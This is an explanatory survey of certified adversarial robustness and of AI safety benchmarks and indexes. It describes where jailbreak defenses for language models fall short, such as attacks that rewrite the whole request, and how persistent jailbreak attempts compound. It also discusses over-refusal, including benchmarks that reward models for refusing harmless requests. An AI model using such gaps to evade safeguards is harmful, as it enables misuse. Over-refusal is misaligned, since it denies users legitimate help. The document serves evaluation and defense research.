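A small network can have a smaller Lipschitz bound without losing accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two simple image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,619. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

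### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate even if nobody knows the network's Lipschitz constant. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It replaces the network's answer with a vote. The user makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies all the copies and takes the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is more than one half, the certified radius is

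$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This formula also depends on a Lipschitz constant. Noise averages out the network's sharp jumps, so Φ⁻¹(p) can't fall by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, for any network. To change the vote, an attacker has to push p down to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is 0. That requires moving the input by at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

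In practice the user estimates p from the votes and takes a cautious lower limit, which has a small chance α of being too high. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too much for security-critical uses, and that each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs. The error rate seems the lesser problem, because when the votes are unanimous, cutting α from 0.1% to 0.0001% takes only twice as many runs for the same radius. The number of runs matters more because it also limits the radius. If 1,000 runs all agree and α is 0.1%, the lower limit on p is 0.9931, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius can't exceed 1.23. With 100,000 runs, it can reach 1.90.

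Choosing σ is also a compromise, because a small σ works best for small radii and a large σ for large ones, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) points out. The paper uses one smoothed model to choose σ for each image and another to classify it. The proof requires the chosen σ to stay constant near the image, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error rates add. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was about 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that also varied σ. Computation rose by about 60% over standard smoothing.

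All of these certificates apply to the vote. If a company certified the vote but gave users the answer from a single run to save money, that answer would have no guarantee.

### The maximum safe radius

The ideal number would be the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, which *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls the maximum safe radius. Xu (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this distance as a general measure of safety risk. One states a property the network should keep, then measures how far an input can move before the property fails.

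Computing this distance exactly is usually impractical. Even deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that most sound verifiers can only provide a lower bound. A successful attack provides an upper bound, since the safe radius can be no larger than the change it made. If a network has a certified radius of 0.025 and the closest known adversarial example is at a distance of 0.40, the true radius could be anywhere in between.

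Certificates are therefore much better grounds for accepting a network than for rejecting one. A large certified radius guarantees that small changes to the input can't alter the answer, whatever the architecture, but a small one might mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose.

### Estimates that look like certificates

CLEVER, a robustness score introduced in 2018, divides the margin by a local Lipschitz constant, which holds only near the input in question. It estimates this constant by measuring the network's gradient (its sensitivity to tiny changes) at random nearby points and extrapolating to the largest value. The score is a valid certificate if the estimate is exact or too high, but this method can't guarantee that.

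Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. In it, a fragile network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of a few hundred levels. The output is then flat between levels, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. The network then gets a CLEVER score that indicates extreme robustness, although it is about as easy to fool as before. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory and hides the gradient almost as well. Goodfellow also warned that a computer's rounding errors can have the same effect unnoticed, so someone who gets a good score can't tell whether it is correct.

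Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input and so can compute the gradient as if the rounding step were not there. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image benchmark. For attacks aimed at the runner-up label, coarser colours lowered the average score from 0.142 to 0.102 and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither made the network look more robust.

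This answers the rounding example but not the general objection. The test used 200 batches of 1,024 random points. If the gradient were very steep in only a millionth of the surrounding region, the test would miss it about 81% of the time, whereas an attacker would search for it deliberately. The average score was also below 0.206, the average distance at which a strong attack succeeded. That is reassuring, but a better attack might succeed at a smaller distance.

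A more recent score uses the network's probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, compute the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the predicted probabilities shift as the input changes:

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k \,(\nabla_x \log p_k)(\nabla_x \log p_k)^{\top}$$

Here pₖ is the probability of label k. For a small change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore determines the effect of the worst small change of a given size. F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectral norm equals its spectral radius. This makes the score one of the most direct uses of a spectral radius to measure robustness.

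Zhang and colleagues report both the average norm, where lower is better, and the average of its reciprocal, where higher is better. They compare four networks on CIFAR-10 with the success rates of two standard attacks, CW and PGD:

| Network | Average norm of F | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14% | 56% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77 | 39% | 97% |
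| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 125 | 23% | 89% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5 | 55% | 95% |

Both versions of the score correctly rank VGG16 as the hardest network to attack. But the average norm ranks ViT-B-16 above ResNet18, while the reciprocal and both attacks reverse that order. Zhang and colleagues also derived a ranking from upper bounds for each architecture, and it placed VGG16 second to last. They attribute such differences to training, data and approximation errors. This is plausible, but it makes the theoretical ranking a poor guide to choosing a trained network.

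The score can also overstate an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 to resist the CW attack, the average norm of F fell by 66% and CW's success rate fell by 68%, but the PGD attack still succeeded 87% of the time.

A more basic problem is that F depends on how confident the network is. With two labels, its norm is p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of the chosen label and s is the slope of the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 2 and the slope is 10, the norm is 10.5. Multiplying both scores by 5 raises the gap to 10 and the slope to 50, but p(1 − p) shrinks so much that the norm falls to 0.11. The network still gives the same answer to every input, and an attacker has to move the input just as far, yet by this measure it is more than 90 times as robust. The certified radius m/(√2L) doesn't change, because the scaling cancels out. A good score on Zhang and colleagues'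 measure therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust, though it is reasonable to use the score as they propose, as a diagnostic tool alongside attacks.

It can be hard to tell proofs from estimates in newer work. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, measured as the sum of all absolute changes to the input. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29%. The new method treats the network as linear near the input and approximates the distribution of its outputs. The 81% is certified only if the method also bounds the errors from both approximations.

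Software errors can invalidate a certificate even when the theorem behind it is correct. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Underestimating the norm by 5% in each of ten layers would inflate the radius by 67%. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples turned up within that distance at an even higher rate.

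### What a valid certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the kind of change specified in its theorem. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white moves the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 1.73. Brightening the whole picture by 10 of the 255 brightness levels moves it by about 15. Neither change would mislead a person, but both are outside a certified radius of 1.

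For text, a larger certified radius is not always better, because some small changes should alter the answer. Adding "not" to an instruction is a one-word edit, and a language model certified to respond identically after any one-word edit would have to ignore the "not".

Another limit is that certified accuracy, the usual headline figure, may not hold for a different population of inputs. It is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius, so it depends on which inputs were tested. A user can compute the radius for a new input, but as Brau and colleagues stress, the result shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mislabels a photograph, it will give every image within the radius the same wrong label.

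Stable behaviour can be harmful, so a chatbot's certified radius is reassuring only if the stable answer is safe. To certify that a chatbot refuses harmful requests, one has to choose a set of them and check that it refuses each one before proving that it also refuses similar requests. The proof can't show whether the set was complete.

### Image models

Until recently, most Lipschitz-based image classifiers had no more than 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled LipNeXt to 2 billion parameters, using a training method that keeps the weights orthogonal with little extra computation. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, it reached 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% ordinary accuracy. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% ordinary accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier model.

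This is progress, but the protection is still narrow. A change of Euclidean distance 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, alters each value by less than one brightness level. Even at that distance, more than three-quarters of the test images have no certified correct answer. On the easier CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model reached 81.7% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255 with computer-generated images added to its training data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

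The ranking of networks also depends on the radius. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results without generated images include two sizes of LipNeXt and an older network, AOL:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

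The networks' ranking at the larger radius is the exact reverse of their ranking at the smaller one. Anyone ranking them by a proved number must first decide how strong an attacker to expect.

### Language models

Lipschitz certificates are much less useful for language models. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it computes its weights from the same input it applies them to. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

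Newhouse and colleagues changed the attention mechanism to make a bound possible and trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that high, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius with more than 260 zeros after the decimal point. But on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it may well be quite stable even though the bound can't prove it.

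Other researchers measure an attack by the number of tokens it changes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use a form of smoothing that makes copies of the prompt, deletes random parts of each and combines the model's responses. In a simple case, suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10 of them at random and an attacker replaces 5. About 58% of the copies then contain none of the replaced tokens, so the attacker can influence at most about 42% of the responses. If the model would refuse on more than 92% of copies of the original prompt, it will still refuse on a majority after the attack.

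A prompt with 90% of its words missing is hard to understand, so Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with incomplete prompts. On Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a measured result for one family of attacks. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens, so it does not cover a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request.

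Counting tokens is also a crude measure of how much a text has changed. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that replacing words with synonyms can make a model answer wrongly even though the meaning stays the same. They filter the altered prompts by meaning before combining the results, and report larger certified bounds with less computation than earlier methods.

Some certificates for language models depend on assumptions about the attack itself. SmoothLLM changes random characters in a prompt and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, since the success rates of two known types of attack declined gradually instead of dropping straight to zero. It proposes assuming instead that a jailbreak fails with probability at least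 1 − ε after k changes. This fits the evidence better, but the value of ε comes from known attacks, and the certificate would not apply to a new jailbreak that survives such changes more often than ε allows.

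## The case for one comparable safety score

People who favour a comparable score argue that a hospital choosing a chatbot should at least be able to see how the candidates did on the same test, marked in the same way. The hospital has to pick from the models on sale now and can't wait for a proof that covers everything its patients might type. A certified radius won't help it choose.

Buyers can already compare models on capability. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point points out that public leaderboards rank models on intelligence and price within hours of their release, while developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. Two developers that each report 99% safe answers may have used different prompts and counted different things as failures. A shared test makes their results comparable, and a public ranking gives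 developers near the bottom a reason to improve. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), an early attempt at a common standard, took its risk categories from developers' own acceptable use policies, so the choice of categories is hard for them to dismiss.

Merging the results into one number can also make comparisons easier to check. Someone comparing dozens of models on ten measures will rarely find a model that is best on all ten, so they have to combine the measures somehow. If they publish a formula, other people can check and criticise how they combined them, which is much harder with a private judgement.

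Frequent testing can also be inexpensive. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They used a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. By choosing each question based on a model's earlier answers, they could estimate its full score on several of the benchmarks from about ten questions, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

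### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the newest score of this kind, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on 1 December 2026.

The index comes with a taxonomy that Artificial Analysis developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners, which divides risks into five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The first version of the index covers only parts of two areas. It includes offensive hacking from the cybersecurity area, and self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons from the content area.

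The data come from five evaluations. FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA are adapted from public evaluations. The original OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether common jailbreak techniques can overcome a model's refusals.

Each model gets harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the percentage of harmful requests it refuses and the percentage of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals because the harms are serious.

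Artificial Analysis left bias, manipulation and ideological preference out of its Safety Index because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. This is a sensible way to start a shared score, since people who disagree about what counts as bias would otherwise reject the whole ranking. But the index covers a good deal less than a buyer might assume from its name. A bank whose chatbot reads customer records would probably worry more about privacy than about nerve agents. Artificial Analysis says this version is only a starting point, and plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks.

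The index's score also depends on any safety filter around the network, not on the network alone. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, so it tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without any separate safety filter. If two companies had the same network, and one sold access to it behind a filter while the other published the weights, they could get different scores. That is fair to a buyer who wants to know what an attacker can do.

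Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, has made a related complaint about a different index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it objected that the approach penalises open models, whose business users can build in the controls they need. This is a good objection if the score is meant to predict what happens in a well-run business, but much weaker if the worry is misuse, because someone who downloads the weights to misuse them won't add the controls.

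### AILuminate and company grades

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives grades instead of a percentage. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, AILuminate sends prompts to a system, and specialised evaluator models identify which responses violate a written standard. The share of responses that violate the standard determines a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, both overall and for each hazard.

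Grades are generally relative to two reference systems, which MLCommons picks from smaller open-weight models. A system's grade can therefore change when the references change, even if its behaviour stays the same. This matters little to a buyer who wants something safer than the ordinary alternatives, but it would be awkward for a regulator who wanted a fixed limit.

MLCommons publishes grades for systems tested in English and French, and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. Its jailbreak benchmark is still a draft, at version 0.5, so the established grade does not yet cover resistance to attack, which is a significant gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good under normal use, but that safety fell in every model tested when the prompts were adversarial. The Artificial Analysis index has included jailbreaks in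 its score from the start.

AILuminate also counts only violations, so a model that refused every request would presumably do very well. But a coarse grade reflects the noise in the results better than a percentage with a decimal point. MLCommons warns of errors from the choice of prompts and from automatic marking of subjective criteria. If a system violates the standard on 2% of 1,000 random prompts, sampling alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate it from a system at 2.5%.

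The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades companies, not models, from A to F. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from current harms to governance, and the institute averaged their grades. Such a grade might help a customer decide which supplier to trust, but not which of that supplier's models to use.

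### How weights decide close contests

Suppose model A refuses more harmful requests than model B but also more harmless ones. The table gives their scores under two sets of weights, with the weight on refusing harmful requests first.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score at 0.8/0.2 | Score at 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| B | 88% | 92% | 88.8 | 89.6 |

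Model A scores higher than model B when refusals get 80% of the weight, but lower when they get 60%. The order flips at about 76%, even though the models stay the same and refusals get the most weight in both cases.

It is hard to say which weights are right without knowing how often people make harmful requests. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, A would answer 50 harmful ones and refuse 299,700 harmless ones, while B would answer 120 and refuse 79,920. Choosing A prevents 70 harmful answers at the cost of 219,780 needless refusals, or about 3,140 for each harmful answer prevented. For a question about bioweapons that might be a bargain, whereas for a request for a rude limerick it clearly isn't. (In practice the cost would be much lower, because test designers often choose harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary ones cause far fewer refusals.)

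The type of mean also affects the ranking. With an ordinary average weighted 0.8/0.2, a model that refused everything would score 80, ahead of the 79 scored by a model that refuses 75% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. Including harmless requests therefore stops the useless model from coming first but doesn't necessarily put it last. A weighted harmonic mean would give it zero, because that mean is zero whenever either rate is zero.

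Real rankings can depend on weights in the same way. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported results on HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark with four risk areas, including these for models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Risk area | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Content safety | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Societal | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.95 | 0.95 |
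| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was level or ahead in three of the four areas, but GPT-5 had the higher average because of its large lead in the first area. If content safety counted for more than half of the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would come first. A company that runs a chatbot for teenagers might well want similar weights.

Changing the weights can't reverse every comparison, though. Both models beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four areas, so no choice of weights would put it ahead of either. A composite score is quite reliable when one model is better in every area, but when models have different strengths, the score mostly reflects its designers' priorities.

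Models with the same total can also have different strengths. In the preliminary results in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, four models each score 71 out of 100 overall, but their scores on one of the three listed components range from 48 to 55. By the test set out earlier, the total is enough to choose between those four only if the buyer doesn't care which component the points come from.

Equal weights have the same problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that index makers should justify their weights and report distinct abilities separately. Of the eight benchmarks in their study, five test whether a model refuses harmful requests and only one tests for over-refusal, so an unweighted average would reward refusing five times as heavily as answering. Artificial Analysis justifies favouring refusals by the severity of the harms. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of its weighting,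 but severity alone doesn't determine whether refusals should count for 60% or 80%.

### Benchmarks as elections

Ranking the models on each test and combining the rankings might avoid the need for weights. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, also limits this method.

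Suppose that model X beats model Y on three tests and loses to it on two. X has an average rank of 1.4 and Y of 1.6, so X leads. Then a third model, Z, is added to the comparison. It comes last on the three tests that X won, and on the other two it finishes behind Y but ahead of X. X's average rank worsens to 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y now leads. Adding Z reversed the order of X and Y, even though their test results didn't change and Z has the worst average rank of the three.

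Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, shows that no formula can entirely remove this kind of problem. With at least three candidates, every rule that always turns the voters' rankings into one consistent ranking has at least one of three defects. It can rank a candidate below one that every voter likes less, it can let a third candidate affect the order of two others, or it can let a single voter decide the whole ranking. For a benchmark, the last defect would mean that one test determined the ranking and the others had no effect.

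Averaging scores avoids the theorem, because a score of 95% contains more information than a rank of first. Adding Z can't change the average score of X or Y. But the problem returns if the index rescales its scores by the best and worst models in the table. Even without rescaling, averages can be fragile. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that in both groups, the more the tests disagreed about which models were best, the more easily trivial changes could alter the overall ranking.

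In a broad safety index, most of the tests are redundant if they all agree, and the final ranking is fragile if they disagree. Keeping the scope narrow, as Artificial Analysis has done, probably makes the ranking more stable but gives buyers information about fewer risks.

### Failures that an average hides

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores ranging from 52.4% to 86.2% for the 20 models. The mean across all models was 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A buyer who saw only the best overall score, 86.2%, would have had little reason to suspect that models in general did so badly in that area.

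An average can also treat a trivial failure and a catastrophic one as equal. Suppose that models C and D each handle a million requests and each give 100 bad answers, so that both have a failure rate of 0.01%. All of C's bad answers are crude insults. So are 99 of D's, but the other is a working recipe for a nerve agent. If an insult counts as one unit of harm and the recipe as a million, C causes 100 units of harm and D causes 1,000,099. Weighting by severity would separate the two models, but then the ranking depends on a figure of a million that somebody had to make up. (Rules that forbid trading one hazard off against another are a different solution.)

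Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by testing only harms that almost everyone condemns, so its score doesn't weigh insults against weapon recipes. The harms it covers still differ in scale, since bad advice to someone at risk of self-harm is terrible for that person, while help with a weapon could kill thousands.

A small test would also probably miss the recipe. A random sample of 1,000 requests from D's million has about a 10% chance of revealing any bad answers and a 0.1% chance of revealing the recipe. If a model passes 1,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow nearly 3,000 failures in a million requests. We would need about three million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

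Asking mostly dangerous questions makes a test more efficient, but the short adaptive tests described above can't replace a test of that kind. They estimate the average well because they concentrate on questions on which models differ. Before their analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped every question on which all the models got the same result, since such questions can't help to rank them. This is reasonable for ranking, but a question that every current model passes could still expose a serious fault in the next model.

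In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way round the shortage of tests. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, however small, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so one can extrapolate to many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method is very promising for ordinary use, but it assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will look for prompts that don't.

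A high average can also mislead by hiding inconsistency across repeated attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the rate of solving a family at least once exceeded the rate of solving it reliably by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

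A fall of this size is unsurprising. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. The exam tests basic competence, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies when an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

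Gray Swan puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against the first model and 95% of the time against the second. These figures are only illustrations, because a request that fails once will often fail again. Even so, the same model could be described as "98.6% safe" or as one that a persistent attacker can jailbreak half the time, and the first description makes it sound much safer.

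### How much of a safety score is capability?

A safety score might also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They use the title word to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, adjusting the safety benchmarks where needed so that a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

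| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
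| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table tracked general capability at least as closely as typical capability benchmarks track each other. On the last three, more capable models tended to do worse. An average over all six might therefore barely change as capability increased, even if scores rose a lot on the first three and fell a lot on the last three.

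The choice of formula can matter as much as the property being measured. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. A developer could make a larger model look better calibrated just by choosing the Brier score.

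How much this correlation with capability weakens the case for a comparable score depends on who is using the score. If a more capable model really does repeat fewer falsehoods, a buyer benefits whatever the cause, so TruthfulQA is still useful for choosing between models. The correlation is a much bigger problem for a developer that claims credit for safety research, or for a funder that wants to know whether the research worked. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, but they also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The 26 models in the study ranged from very small to large, which tends to raise correlations, so the correlations might be weaker among today's leading models.

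Later work supports the main finding and makes it more specific. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what each is supposed to measure. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks in the same group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse.

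Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions to see why this happens. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. HELM Safety uses BBQ to cover discrimination, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

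In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, models use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They score lower if their predictions differ between groups, so a model whose predictions reflect real inequality more accurately may get a worse fairness score.

Safety benchmarks on the same topic often ranked models quite differently. Desai and colleagues do not conclude from this that the benchmarks are bad, since bias or safety may have several aspects that need not be correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. In their data, one underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found that the first two were almost unrelated. This is strong evidence against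 treating safety as one ability that different tests measure with different amounts of noise.

Both studies do support Artificial Analysis's decision to measure both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Models that scored well on the first tended to score badly on the second, so an index that measured only refusals would reward overcaution. Artificial Analysis also plots its index against its own measure of intelligence, so readers can see how far the two rise together.

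For AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked directly whether one safety score can replace another. Three benchmarks had results for the same 18 models. R-Judge asks a model to say whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, and its specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly passes. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out. A different model came first on each:

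| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

A developer who relied on AgentHarm alone would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which followed most of the hidden instructions and labelled nearly all harmless records unsafe. Its high AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of ability, because agents get credit for harmful steps they don't complete, whether they refuse or fail. A plain average of the three columns would favour o3-mini, which seems the right choice here. This supports composite scores, since a mixture of tests can expose a model that looks safe on only one.

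R-Judge's main measure is F1. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Comparisons of only a few models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Showing that two kinds of safety conflict or go together therefore takes many more than seven models.

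The most encouraging result is that AgentHarm safety scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, across 19 models and after adjusting for general knowledge, though the uncertainty is large. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so a buyer worried about that can put some trust in either score. A test such as InjecAgent is more relevant for a buyer who is more worried about hidden instructions in incoming emails.

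## The case for several separate measures

People who favour a profile of measures think safety should normally be reported as several results side by side, without merging them. A buyer who needs one test for harmful requests and another for hidden instructions would then see both results. The central argument for a profile is that hazards differ in kind. Leaking medical records and helping someone build a weapon hurt different people and need different remedies, so a very good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

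### Profiles in practice

The best-known profile of language models is HELM, the Stanford project that preceded HELM Safety. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and tried to measure seven things on each: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They could measure 98 of the resulting 112 combinations. The full table shows the 14 gaps, which an average would hide.

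Accuracy, robustness and fairness usually rose together, so for many purposes one of them could stand in for the other two. But some of the exceptions were large. On a test of questions about stories, a model with 530 billion parameters had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, which fell to 38.9% after small changes to the text, such as added typos. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on one multiple-choice test and better calibrated on another, so accuracy was no substitute for measuring calibration.

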